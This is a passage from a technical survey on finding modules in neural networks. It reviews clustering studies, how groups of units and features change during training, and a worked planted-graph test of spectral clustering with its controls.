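Shuffling keeps the weights of each layer but not the total weight at each unit. If training concentrates strong weights on a few units, shuffling spreads them out, so the n-cut can change for reasons unrelated to modules. This may explain the strange L1 result, because scattering a few strong weights over many units can leave small clumps of units that barely connect to the rest, and such clumps have a very low n-cut. In the networks shown, a second shuffle that moved only the non-zero weights gave lower n-cuts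 than the full shuffle, but higher than those of the trained networks.

Planted graphs could show how serious this problem is. A researcher could generate layered graphs with very uneven degrees and no modules, and count how often the shuffle test reports them as significantly clusterable. This would measure the test's false positive rate, which can't be measured on trained networks without knowing whether they have modules.

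Filan and colleagues also came close to planting modules in a neural network. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags. They multiplied weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and weights between units with the same tag by 4.6, which leaves the average absolute weight unchanged. After training on digits and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled versions, and were about as accurate as ordinary networks. The results for this experiment are n-cuts. Comparing the final groups with the tags would make it a planted test, although training may move a unit out of its original group.

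### Removing groups to test their function

Hod and colleagues tested whether groups of units like these have particular functions. They divided small networks into 16 groups and large ones into 32, then split each group by layer. They compared each part with 19 random sets of units of the same size from the same layer.

Their first test measured a group's importance by setting all weights into and out of the group to zero and recording how much accuracy fell. Other tests measured coherence, or how much the units in a group respond to the same thing. One of these generated an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can excite all the units, they probably detect related features.

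To combine the results for a network, they ranked each group against its 19 random sets, turned the rank into a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and averaged $-\log p$ over all groups. Without any specialization, the average would be 0.98. For digit networks divided into groups by their weights, the average for importance was 2.13, so unusually many groups were among the most damaging to remove.

However, in a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the method found a few important groups among many unimportant ones. The weight-based groups scored 1.50, above the expected 0.98, but only 0.68 on a second measure, where 1 means that the average group does as much damage as a random set.

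The groups were also coherent, in that a single image could often excite the whole group. But they were mostly not specific to one class of image, and removing a group tended to affect the classes more evenly than removing a random set did. Dividing the network by weights gave results of similar quality to dividing it by correlations.

None of the main experiments had a known correct division into modules. As an illustration, the researchers trained a network on the two-digit task and drew the input pattern associated with each group in its first layer. Almost every group responded to one half of the image. This agrees with the intended division, but it covers only the first layer.

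Removal tests do not detect modules that a method missed, and they give little evidence about whether a group has the right members. If a method returns eight of a true module's ten units plus two others, removing that group would probably still do a lot of damage. In a planted graph, the true members are known, so comparing them with the group would reveal the error.

### Groups depend on what similarity means

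In weight graphs, dropout gave some of the lowest n-cuts. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) offer an explanation that makes this result less encouraging. They trained more than 300 networks on handwritten digits and grouped the units in each hidden layer by how similarly they functioned.

They used four measures of similarity, each with and without normalization. Two are "upstream" measures, which compare how units respond to inputs:

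- how much the activations of two units vary together over the dataset;
- how similarly two units react to small changes in the input.

The other two are "downstream" measures, which compare how units affect what comes after them:

- how similarly changes in two units affect the network's final layer;
- how much the effect of one unit on the training error depends on the other.

For the last measure, the similarity of units $i$ and $j$ is

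$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_s}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the error on example $s$, and $K$ is the number of examples. For each measure they then searched for the partition with the highest modularity $Q$, and compared $Q$ with its value in 100 untrained networks of each architecture.

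They expected dropout to lower modularity, because it should encourage a network to spread each function over many units. Instead, it raised modularity more than any other form of regularization, especially for the upstream measures. The number of groups hardly changed, but the units in each group became near-copies of one another. This makes sense, because if dropout switches off one unit, a copy can still provide the same information. A set of copies is a real group in the graph, and a method would rightly score well on a planted test for finding it, but its units don't do different jobs within a shared sub-task.

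Hod and colleagues had considered the same problem of redundancy in their own networks. Correlation graphs should be better than weight graphs at finding copies, but the groups found with correlation graphs were not reliably more important or coherent than those found with weight graphs. Networks trained without dropout or L2 regularization also contained important groups. Redundancy therefore probably explains only part of their results.

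Lange and colleagues' main finding is that upstream and downstream measures agreed little on how to group units, although measures of the same kind usually agreed. This held for wider and deeper networks too, but training slightly increased the agreement between the two kinds.

This study can't show that either grouping is wrong, because there is no known answer to compare them with, and both may be right for different purposes. Planted graphs can't show which grouping is better either, because they test a method only after someone has chosen the edges. If the choice of edge changes the groups this much, a near-perfect score on planted graphs removes only a small part of the uncertainty about the modules in a trained network.

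### Training networks to separate

If ordinary training produces only weak modules, researchers can try to create stronger ones. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, first measured how separate the groups in ordinary networks are. Their measure, $C$, is the share of squared weight that lies inside groups:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

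For a network trained on small photographs, the best division into two groups that they found had a $C$ of only about 0.6. An arbitrary division into two equal groups would have about 0.5, so they call the groups "highly enmeshed". The gap may be less meaningful than it looks, since a clustering algorithm would usually find a division slightly better than 0.5 in a matrix of random weights. This is compatible with the results of Filan and colleagues, who found groups that were clearly better than chance but still had most of their edge weight leading outside the group.

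Golechha and colleagues then assigned the units to four groups themselves and added a reward for high $C$ to the training objective. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned modular addition with its components completely divided into separate groups, so its structural modules are known with certainty.

The researchers tested each module's function by running the network with only that module switched on, and then with only that module switched off. The first test shows whether a module is sufficient for a task, and the second whether it is necessary. In the photograph network, one module was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. But the groups in a network trained without the reward also specialized in particular classes.

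The language models specialized even less. A modular version of Google's Gemma trained on chemistry questions did not divide the question categories among its modules, and it performed worse than the ordinary version. In a modular version of OpenAI's GPT-2, no single module could predict the right answer for 80% of the examples.

The reward made circuits smaller. For the photograph network, the researchers removed connections that didn't contribute to recognizing a given class and counted what remained. On average, the ordinary network needed 61% more parameters than the modular one. The reward acted against only 1,024 of about 271,000 parameters, so removing those connections can't by itself explain the difference.

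These experiments bear on the second assumption behind the planted test, that structural modules are also functional ones. The researchers chose the structural modules and trained the networks to keep them apart, but found no more specialization than in ordinary networks. The tasks may have had parts that the tests didn't look for, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that their modules may be at the wrong scale. Even so, a method that recovered these modules perfectly would not have found groups with clear, separate roles.

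### An algorithm adapted to layered networks

Soligo and colleagues had more success with their small grid-navigation networks. They gave every unit a position and penalized each weight according to its size and length. At intervals during training, they also swapped the positions of units in the same layer if this reduced the penalty. The inputs and outputs became grouped by direction, with the inputs for horizontal position near the outputs for horizontal movement, and likewise for vertical.

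The standard Louvain algorithm often divided these networks badly. An input unit can connect to many units in the next layer, and some of the groups that Louvain returned covered too few layers to describe a path from input to output. Soligo and colleagues therefore ran it without the input units, then added each input to the group with which it had the strongest connection. A final stage merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the score

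$$M = \text{average isolation} + \text{ARI}.$$

The isolation of a group is the weight inside it divided by the sum of that weight and the weight crossing its boundary. The ARI measures how closely the partition matches that of the correlation graph. Merging groups usually increases isolation because the weight between them becomes internal, but it lowers the ARI if the merged groups do not correspond to groups in the correlation graph.

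The merging stage raised isolation by 16.8% and the ARI by 33.7%. Because it maximizes these same quantities, the increases show that the search works but are not independent evidence that the modules are correct. The ARI also means something different here than in a planted test, because neither of the two partitions it compares is known to be right.

The task provides better evidence because movement along each axis is a natural sub-task. The modules matched the axes in both two and three dimensions, and the researchers confirmed the modules' roles by changing weights inside them. The division by axis is close to a known answer, although a trained network need not divide the task this way.

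One task also shows a limit of partitions, which can assign each input to only one module. The agent has to reach the correct one of two keys, so the modules for horizontal and vertical movement both need the input that identifies the correct key. Both modules kept using that input even under the strongest penalty.

The table summarizes how these studies checked their groups.

| Study | What an edge measures | Comparison | Test of function | Known answer |
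|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Whether a weight exceeds a threshold | Three source networks | Replacing activations with averages, in the follow-up | Yes, in the synthetic tests |
| Filan and colleagues | Absolute weight | Networks with shuffled weights | None | No |
| Hod and colleagues | Absolute weight or rank correlation | Random sets of the same size and layer | Removal, and images that excite a group | No, apart from an illustration |
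| Lange and colleagues | Similar responses or similar effects | Untrained networks | None beyond the similarity measures | No |
| Golechha and colleagues | Weight or similarity of gradients | Chance level and ordinary networks | Switching modules on and off | For structure only, when the team assigned the modules |
| Soligo and colleagues | Absolute weight, checked against correlation | Standard Louvain | Changing weights inside modules | No, but the axes of movement suggest one |
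| Shilov and colleagues | Importance for the same predictions | Random baseline | Removing a group or its neighbours | Not for the partition |

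## Following modules across training

The studies in the previous section mostly examined networks after training. An evolving block model is a good stand-in for a network in training only if the network's modules grow, merge, split and vanish in roughly the same way as the block model's. A few researchers have looked for such changes by comparing the groups they find in a network at several checkpoints.

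### Groups that become larger or more distinct

In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) studied image classifiers at 20 evenly spaced points in training. For each class of image, they listed the 50 neurons in a layer with the highest average activation. The neurons on these lists became the nodes of a graph. To weight the edge between two neurons, they took the share of each class's images on which both neurons exceeded their own average activations, then added these shares across classes. They then ran the Louvain algorithm on each graph.

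In the second layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, the eight largest groups contained 241 neurons at the first point and 275 at the last. For a network trained on small photographs, the number rose from 66 to 162. On all four datasets with correct labels, the correlation between average group size and training accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.82.

This growth doesn't show that any particular module grew, because Mostafa and Mondal ranked the groups by size and did not match them over time. The largest group at the end may share few members with the largest group at the start. The graph probably gains nodes too. In the first layer of the digit network, the number of neurons on only one digit's list rose from 110 to 156, and lists that overlap less contain more neurons in total. Groups can also grow when the network learns little. In the control experiment, which used randomly assigned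 labels, the digit network reached only 12% training accuracy, but its eight largest groups still grew by 65%, from 37 neurons to 61, compared with 14% for the network that learned the task.

*Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks* (Gu, Mattar and colleagues, 2023) reports modules that became fewer and more distinct. The researchers trained 120 copies of a Hebbian network, whose connections also change during the task according to the activity of the units they join. Each copy had 120 hidden units and had to recognize whether an input matched the one from five steps earlier. Training lasted 1,000 epochs, and after every ten the researchers ran the network on a sequence of 2,500 test inputs. They divided each sequence into 50 windows and linked hidden units by the correlation of their activations within each window.

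The number of groups fell sharply early in training, while modularity rose. A faint modular pattern was already visible at epoch 10, and the modules were clear by epoch 770. The first groups may have been largely arbitrary, because most units had correlations close to 1 at that stage, which left the algorithm almost no contrast to use in dividing the graph. If so, the number of groups could have fallen without any modules merging.

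Gu and colleagues also used a version of Louvain that follows units from one window to the next, and found that units changed module more often as training progressed. All 50 windows come from the same test sequence, so this measures how modules rearrange while the network performs its task, not how they change from one epoch to the next. Part of the increase may be noise, because the correlations moved towards zero during training, and a correlation measured over 50 time points has a standard error of about 0.14 when the true value is zero.

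As each network trained, its modularity and accuracy rose together. From the middle of training onwards, however, when the 120 networks were compared at the same stage, the more modular ones tended to be less accurate.

### Activity separates before weights do

The point in training at which a module seems to appear depends on how the graph is built. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at every step, to remember two independent on-off signals. They divided its 40 neurons into two halves before training and penalized the network for any information shared between the two halves' activities. They then calculated the modularity $Q$ of this fixed division in two graphs, one built from correlations between activities and the other from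 weights.

Functional modularity, computed from correlations, rose quickly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps. Structural modularity, computed from weights, rose more slowly and stayed lower. Averaged over 20 runs, the final values were 0.30 for functional modularity and 0.11 for structural modularity. If the two halves have equal total connections, about 80% of the correlation but only about 61% of the weight is inside the halves, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

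The time course comes from the ten runs that ended with clearly modular weights. In the other ten, the weights never separated properly. In one of these runs, shown in the paper, one half of the network did both jobs and the other half lost most of its connections. This also satisfies the penalty, because a half whose activity is mostly noise shares little information with the other. A second task, separating two mixed chaotic signals, gave the same order of events over all 20 runs.

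Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialization probably drives the structural change. The order of events is weak evidence for that, since the activity can't reorganize unless the weights change. Small adjustments to many weights may be enough to separate the activity, long before the large weights are concentrated inside the halves. The effect of L2 regularization, which shrinks weights, fits this explanation. Removing it left functional modularity in the second task at 0.38 but lowered structural modularity from 0.09 to 0.01. Much of the structural modularity may therefore come from the slow removal of weights that the separated halves no longer need.

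These modules appear later in the weights than in the activity. At the end of the second task, a modularity algorithm applied to the correlation graph recovered the planted halves with an NMI of 0.93. Without the penalty on shared information, the NMI was 0.02.

### Circuits and features in language models

In language models, researchers have followed circuits and features rather than modules in a graph. The clearest example of one forming is the circuit of two attention heads that continues A B C A B with C. According to Barez and colleagues, it formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022. Before that, the earlier occurrence of A B did not improve the models' predictions.

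Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the circuit's formation caused the new ability by building the first head's contribution into the architecture. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. Barez and colleagues describe another case, from 2026, in which Bruijns and colleagues introduced one task before another during training, and the model formed separable circuits for the two tasks, one after the other.

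Researchers usually trace the history of a circuit, such as the two-head circuit, by starting from the finished mechanism and looking back through the checkpoints. This can show when the circuit formed, but it will miss a circuit that formed and vanished before training ended.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided this problem by learning features from several checkpoints at once. They used a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs the activations $x_c$ of each checkpoint $c$ as

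$$\hat{x}_c = W_c f + b_c.$$

Here $f$ is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero for any given token. All checkpoints share $f$, but each has its own matrix $W_c$, whose $i$-th column is the activity pattern of feature $i$ at that checkpoint. If the column is close to zero, the checkpoint doesn't have the feature.

To see which features mattered, they tested whether the model gave a verb the right form for its subject. Let $E_{i,c}$ be the estimated effect of removing feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ on the model's preference for the correct form over the wrong one. The relative importance of the feature at that checkpoint is

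$$R_{i,c} = \frac{|E_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{i,c'}|}.$$

The table shows four of the features in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The columns give each feature's relative importance after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
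| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The letters "man", usually as a noun | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The first feature fades, the second appears and then disappears, the third appears late, and the fourth disappears and then returns. Accuracy hardly changed between the last two checkpoints, although new features kept appearing. Bayazit and colleagues note that most features shared only by the first and last checkpoints are hard to interpret, and that many respond to random tokens or punctuation, so the evidence that features return is weak.

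The researchers describe features that merge in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens of training, many important features worked in only one language, such as one that detected the main verb in English. Later, features that served several languages became more common. The researchers compared the ten most important features for each language and found much more overlap after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, especially among languages in Latin script, although the overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had first decreased slightly. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and much of Hindi's overlap came from detectors for punctuation and brackets.

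These results are consistent with mergers, but the crosscoder can't show a merger directly. Because all checkpoints share $f$, a feature has the same strength on a given token at every checkpoint, and only its pattern $W_c$ can differ. If two language-specific features combined into one, the crosscoder would show two features fading and a third appearing. It would show the same thing if the third feature had developed separately and made the other two unnecessary. A feature that gradually changed its meaning would also look like a death followed by a birth.

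The checkpoints are also far apart. About 99% of Pythia's training lies between the second and third columns of the table, so the order of events in that period is unknown. The crosscoder finds single features, with no edges between them, so it can't show a group of features gaining or losing members. Bayazit and colleagues suggest extending the analysis to circuits.

### Graph events and their counterparts in training

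The evidence is much better for some events than for others:

| Graph event | Possible counterpart in training | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Existing units take on a new function together | Documented for circuits and single features |
| Growth | More units join in an existing function | Supposed; groups are larger later in training, but nobody in these studies followed one group |
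| Merger | One mechanism takes over from several specialized ones | Suggested by features shared between languages |
| Split | A group with mixed functions divides into specialists | Documented only where training forced two chosen halves apart |
| Death | A group loses its function | Documented for single features on one task; supposed for modules |

The model may still use even the features documented as dead for something else, because a relative importance near zero means only that a feature no longer affects the choice of verb form.

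Splits have the weakest support. Tomoda and colleagues trained neurons with no separate roles to form two specialized groups, but they chose the groups in advance and used a training objective that pushed them to separate. Attention heads may offer a more natural example. Barez and colleagues mention that heads may specialize through symmetry breaking, in which interchangeable parts take on different roles. Calling this a split would also require evidence that the heads had first formed one module.

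### New modules made of old units

Ordinary training creates no units, so a new module has to form from existing ones. In Beckus and Atia's birth-death benchmark, however, the generator adds new nodes to the graph, so a method can detect a module's birth from the change in the list of nodes alone.

Recruitment also makes it harder to tell a birth from a split. Suppose 12 units leave a group of 40 and start to perform a new function together. In an event graph, where arrows link each module to those that continue it, the original group would have one arrow to the remaining 28 units and another to the 12 that left. This would count as a split, although the function is new. Only a test of what the 40 units did before could distinguish the two cases.

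The reverse problem arises when a module dies, because its units remain after their function is gone. In the failed run of Tomoda and colleagues, half of the neurons had almost no connections left but were still in the graph. Louvain assigns every node to a group, so it would have to assign these neurons to groups too. A generator that deletes the nodes of a dying module doesn't test how a method handles leftover units.

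A more suitable generator would therefore include background nodes that belong to no module. It would simulate a module's birth by gradually adding edges among some of these nodes, and its death by removing those edges and returning the nodes to the background. The answer key would have to mark background nodes as unassigned, and the score would have to penalize methods that report modules among them.

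### What a second checkpoint adds

Pooling snapshots helps less when edges persist, and most of a neural network's weights barely change between neighbouring checkpoints. The loss is easy to calculate when no node changes module. If each pair of nodes keeps its previous state with probability $\xi$ at each step, only a share $1-\xi$ of the edges in a new snapshot are new evidence. A sequence of $T$ snapshots therefore contains as much evidence as

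$$T_{\text{eff}} = 1 + (T-1)(1-\xi)$$

independent snapshots. For two groups and a mean degree of 16, a single snapshot needs a gap of 8 between $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$. Pooling the sequence multiplies the number of independent edges by $T_{\text{eff}}$, which lowers the gap to $8/\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}$. With 20 snapshots, the results are:

| Chance that a pair keeps its state, $\xi$ | Equivalent number of independent snapshots | Gap needed |
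|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.19 | 7.3 |
| 0.999 | 1.02 | 7.9 |

At $\xi = 0.99$, 19 further snapshots lower the gap by less than a tenth.

The same reasoning applies to weights, although they are continuous. Each weight can be treated as the sum of a part that reflects the modules and noise, such as a remnant of the random starting values. If the module part stays the same and the noise at two checkpoints has correlation $\rho$, averaging the checkpoints multiplies the variance of the noise by $(1+\rho)/2$. The variance falls by half if the noise is independent, but by only 0.5% if $\rho = 0.99$.

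Stable results across checkpoints are poor evidence that a method is right. If accidental irregularities in the weights lead it to split a module in two, the irregularities and the mistake will probably both persist at the next checkpoint. On a block model that redraws its edges at each snapshot, the mistake would vary between snapshots, and pooling snapshots would help remove it.

Checkpoints further apart contain more new evidence, but their modules are harder to match because they have had more time to change. Building a correlation graph from fresh inputs reduces the sampling error in the correlations without changing the network. Training the network again from different random weights gives an independent result, but the units of the two networks don't correspond, so a researcher can't simply add up the graphs.

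Persistent weights make it easier to match modules between neighbouring checkpoints, because most modules keep nearly all their members. Changes in the weights can also be informative if they depend on the modules, as Zhang, Moore and Newman pointed out for edges that last for different lengths of time. For example, if training strengthens the weights within a module together, the pattern of small changes could reveal the module even though a second copy of the weights adds little information.

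### Parts that live and die together

*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) proposes using such joint changes to define circuits. It begins with a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units that training selects. The author now thinks this picture takes for granted the difficult part, which is specifying what the units are. The essay's answer, described there as an incomplete synthesis, is to start from the intuition that circuits "live together, die together" and look for things that training selects together.

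If a module is defined as a group of units or features that training preserves or removes as a whole, it could gain some members and lose others and still be the same module, as long as training continued to treat the group that way. To find such modules, a researcher could record how much each unit or feature contributes to the network's performance at many checkpoints, then group those whose contributions rise and fall together.

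Parts of a network that develop at the same time may not belong to the same circuit, because many unrelated abilities improve quickly early in training. Relying on timing could also wrongly separate two interchangeable neurons that serve the same function, because one may fade while the other takes over. A stronger test would be to weaken one part of a suspected circuit, continue training, and compare the other parts with those in an untouched copy of the network. If the other parts fade only in the altered copy, they depended on the weakened part.

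Standard evolving block models can't test a method based on this idea. Once the modules are fixed, most of these models draw or renew each edge independently, so two edges in the same module share no history beyond the events that affect the whole module. A suitable generator would also have to make a module's edges strengthen and weaken together between those events.

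## A worked planted test of a module-finding method

The illustrative test below takes one method through every stage, from designing the graph to reading the results. All its numbers come from calculation, not simulation. The method, which Filan and colleagues applied to trained networks, runs spectral clustering and then compares the resulting n-cut with the n-cuts of 50 shuffled copies of the graph. The planted event is a merger of two modules.

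### A layered graph with two modules

The graph has 2,000 units in four layers of 500. Edges run only between adjacent layers, like the weights of a simple neural network. Each of the two modules contains half the units in every layer. A unit has on average 8 edges to each adjacent layer, so units in the first and last layers have about 8 edges and those in the middle layers have about 16. The graph has 12,000 edges, all with weight 1 in the basic version.

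The share $s$ of a unit's edges that stay in its own module sets how clear the modules are. Each unit has 250 possible partners from its own module in an adjacent layer and 250 from the other module, so the edge probabilities are

$$p_{\text{same}} = \frac{8s}{250}, \qquad p_{\text{different}} = \frac{8(1-s)}{250}.$$

At $s = 0.95$ these are 3.04% and 0.16%. At $s = 0.5$ they are equal, and the graph has no modules. This construction is a stochastic block model with eight blocks, one for each module in each layer.

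### How weak the modules can become

The threshold for a single graph came from following edges outwards and asking whether the evidence grows faster than the noise. The same argument works here if it keeps track of the layers. An edge copies a unit's label with probability $\lambda = 2s - 1$ and otherwise leads to a unit with a random label. From a middle layer, a path can continue along about eight edges to each side, but from an outer layer it can only turn back. The matrix for the growth of the squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

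$$8\lambda^2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with one row and one column per layer. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of zeros and ones is $2\cos(\pi/5) \approx 1.618$, so detection requires

$$8 \times 2\cos(\pi/5) \times \lambda^2 > 1.$$

This gives $\lambda > 0.278$, or $s > 0.64$, so a unit must have more than about 64% of its edges in its own module. At this threshold, a unit in a middle layer has about ten edges inside its module and six outside.

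This four-layer threshold is a heuristic worked out for this example, and it applies only to sparse graphs. It follows the method of Ghasemian and colleagues, but with four layers instead of their two types of edge. Published results support parts of it. Mossel and colleagues note that with two labels the tree threshold is exact even on irregular trees, if the degree is replaced by the tree's branching number, which is its average growth factor. For two-layer graphs, Florescu and Perkins (2015) proved in *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model* that no algorithm can detect the modules at or below the tree argument's threshold. With two layers of 500 units and eight edges per unit, the required share would be 68%. Extra layers lower this share because units in the middle receive evidence from both sides, but even with very many layers it could only fall to 62.5%.

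*Non-backtracking spectra of weighted inhomogeneous random graphs* (Stephan and Massoulié, 2020) covers the other side of the threshold, for graphs in which every pair of nodes can have its own edge probability. Its theorem compares the eigenvalues of the matrix of expected edges with the square root of the largest one. Here the largest is 12.9 and the modules' eigenvalue is $12.9\lambda$, which is separate from the random eigenvalues if $12.9\lambda > \sqrt{12.9}$, the same condition as before.

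Both theorems concern very large graphs. With 2,000 units, the tree approximation fails after about two steps, because three steps would reach $12.9^3 \approx 2{,}170$ units. Recovery will therefore decline gradually around 64% instead of stopping there. Repeating the test with 5,000 units per layer would show whether the decline becomes sharper and stays near 64%.

### A merger that changes few edges

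The merger takes 100 steps, during which $s$ falls in a straight line from 95% to 50%. No unit changes module. The generator only moves edges, from pairs inside a module to pairs in different modules:

1. Put all pairs of units in adjacent layers into a random order, separately for pairs in the same module and pairs in different modules, and separately for each of the three gaps between layers.
2. At the start, connect the first 3,800 same-module pairs and the first 200 different-module pairs in each gap.
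3. At each step, remove the last 18 edges from the first list and connect the next 18 pairs in the second.

The fixed order comes from Granell and colleagues, but here the total number of edges stays at 12,000, so counting edges doesn't reveal the merger. Each step removes 54 edges and adds 54, the fewest changes that give the required densities, so 99.55% of the edges survive from one snapshot to the next.

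This design sets the number of edges in each block directly, so it also avoids the conflict between making few changes and keeping edges random that Cazabet and colleagues described. At every step, any set of same-module pairs of the right size is equally likely, as is any set of different-module pairs of the right size. The two halves of the merging module remain visible only as much as the researcher intended.

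The share reaches 64% at step 69, about 69% of the way through. A method that looks at one snapshot at a time shouldn't lose credit for failing to separate the modules after that. Similarly, *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) reports that all three of its methods scored close to 0 once more than 40% of the edges left their module, and attributes this to the detectability limit. However, that experiment used three average degrees and the limit depends on the degree, so one cut-off is only a rough guide. Calculating the limit for each design, as here, makes it much clearer which errors a method could have avoided.

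Methods that also use earlier snapshots need separate scoring after step 69, as in the merge-split benchmark.

### Layers compete with modules

The layers are also a structure in the graph, and the algorithm may find them instead of the modules. Cutting the graph between the second and third layers severs 4,000 of the 12,000 edges, which gives an n-cut of 0.67. The n-cut of the planted modules is $2(1-s)$, so it rises from 0.10 at the start to 1 at the end:

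| Step | Share of edges inside modules | $\lambda$ | n-cut of the planted modules | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.10 | The modules are clear |
| 44 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | The second eigenvector switches from modules to layers |
| 63 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 | The layer cut has the lower n-cut |
| 69 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.72 | The modules become undetectable |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | No modules remain |

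Spectral clustering switches from separating modules to separating layers earlier than the n-cut would suggest. In the average graph, the Laplacian eigenvector that separates the modules has the eigenvalue $1-\lambda$, and the one that separates early layers from late ones has the eigenvalue 0.5. With $k = 2$, the algorithm uses only the eigenvectors with the two smallest eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector carries no information. Once $\lambda$ falls below 0.5, at about step 44, the second eigenvector is the one that separates the layers. The algorithm would then miss the modules, although they remain detectable for another 25 steps. Random variation between graphs will shift the exact step, so a simulation would have to confirm it.

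The shuffle test can't correct this result, because shuffling rearranges the entries of a weight matrix without changing their sum. A cut between two layers therefore has exactly the same n-cut in the original graph and in every shuffled copy.

This probably explains an odd result from Filan and colleagues, who found no significant clusterability in any pruned network when they asked for two groups. The average n-cuts were between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks. Their networks had 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 units and ten outputs. If pruning leaves the same share of weights in each layer, with the same average size, a cut between the first two hidden layers has an n-cut of 0.34, so the algorithm was probably dividing the networks by layer.

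To fix this, the researcher should also run the test with $k = 4$. The algorithm then uses both eigenvectors, and its ideal answer divides each module into an early half and a late half. Over the whole graph, that answer has an ARI of only 0.50 with the planted partition, although no group mixes the two modules. The researcher should therefore also calculate the ARI within each layer and average the four values. The average is 1 for the ideal answer with $k = 4$ and 0 for a pure layer cut. A third run with $k = 12$, the number that Filan and colleagues mainly used, would show how the method behaves when it has to return far more groups than the graph contains.

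### A second method for comparison

An algorithm can also fail above the threshold because the graph is sparse. *Spectral redemption* (2013) shows this with two groups, 4,000 nodes and an average of three edges per node. The groups are strong enough to detect, but the second eigenvector of the table of edges is uncorrelated with them because a few nodes with unusually many edges dominate the leading eigenvectors. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) lists the normalized Laplacian, which the tested method uses, among the matrices that fail well above the threshold in sparse graphs. The problem shrinks as graphs become denser, but nobody has calculated how large it is for this layered graph.

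So the test needs a reference method that makes better use of the edges. *Spectral redemption* proposes one based on the non-backtracking matrix. This matrix describes a walk along the edges that can't immediately go back over the edge it just used, so the walk can't get trapped around a node with many edges. In block models, the method works down to the threshold for efficient algorithms.

In the layered graph, the non-backtracking matrix should have one eigenvalue near $12.9\lambda$ for the modules and two near 12.9 and 4.9 for the layers, while the eigenvalues due to randomness should stay below 3.6. The researcher can tell the module and layer eigenvectors apart without the planted labels, because the layer eigenvectors are nearly constant within each layer and the module eigenvector has opposite signs on the two halves of each layer. If the reference method finds the modules at step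 60 and spectral clustering does not, then spectral clustering has missed modules that were detectable.

### Controls

**No planted modules.** The first control keeps $s$ at 50% throughout. *Community detection algorithms* describes tests on random graphs as important but usually ignored. In its tests of several methods on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, averaged over 100 graphs per setting, the methods based on modularity always found a few modules. Spectral clustering always returns $k$ groups, so the shuffle test has to reject them here.

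In the basic version, this control is easy to pass because the expected result doesn't depend on the algorithm. Without modules, the original graph is a random arrangement of the same number of edges, like its shuffled copies, so it has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of having the lowest n-cut of all 51 graphs. A different rate would indicate a bug.

A harder version of the test still has no modules but gives some units many more edges than others. Because shuffling evens out these differences, the false-alarm rate could be far from 2%. The researcher should repeat the comparison with a null model that preserves each unit's number of edges to each adjacent layer. To build it, the researcher repeatedly picks two edges between the same two layers and swaps their endpoints in one of those layers. If false alarms are common with the first null model and rare with the second, the uneven edge counts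 are causing them.

Uneven graphs also contain more units that are only weakly attached to the rest. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, show that a small tree of $g$ nodes, attached to the rest of the graph by one edge, sends only $1/(2g-1)$ of its edge ends outwards. For three nodes this is 20%. A planted module with $s = 0.75$ sends out 25%, so the algorithm may cut off the three nodes instead. The basic graph has almost no such trees, since only about three of its 2,000 units have a single edge. Where such trees are common, Zhang and Rohe recommend adding a weak edge between every pair of nodes. In their tests on 37 real networks, this produced much more balanced groups. Without it, the algorithm sometimes returned a group with no internal edges among those they had held back for testing.

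**Heavy-tailed weights.** The basic edges all have weight 1, but trained weights vary in size. Suppose that each edge gets a random weight unrelated to the modules. Stephan and Massoulié's formula then replaces the condition on $\lambda$ with

$$12.9\,\lambda^2 > \frac{\langle w^2\rangle}{\langle w\rangle^2},$$

where the right-hand side is the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. For the absolute values of weights from a bell curve it is 1.57, which moves the limit from step 69 to about step 61. This limit applies to methods that use the weights as they are. A method that ignored them could still find the modules until step 69.

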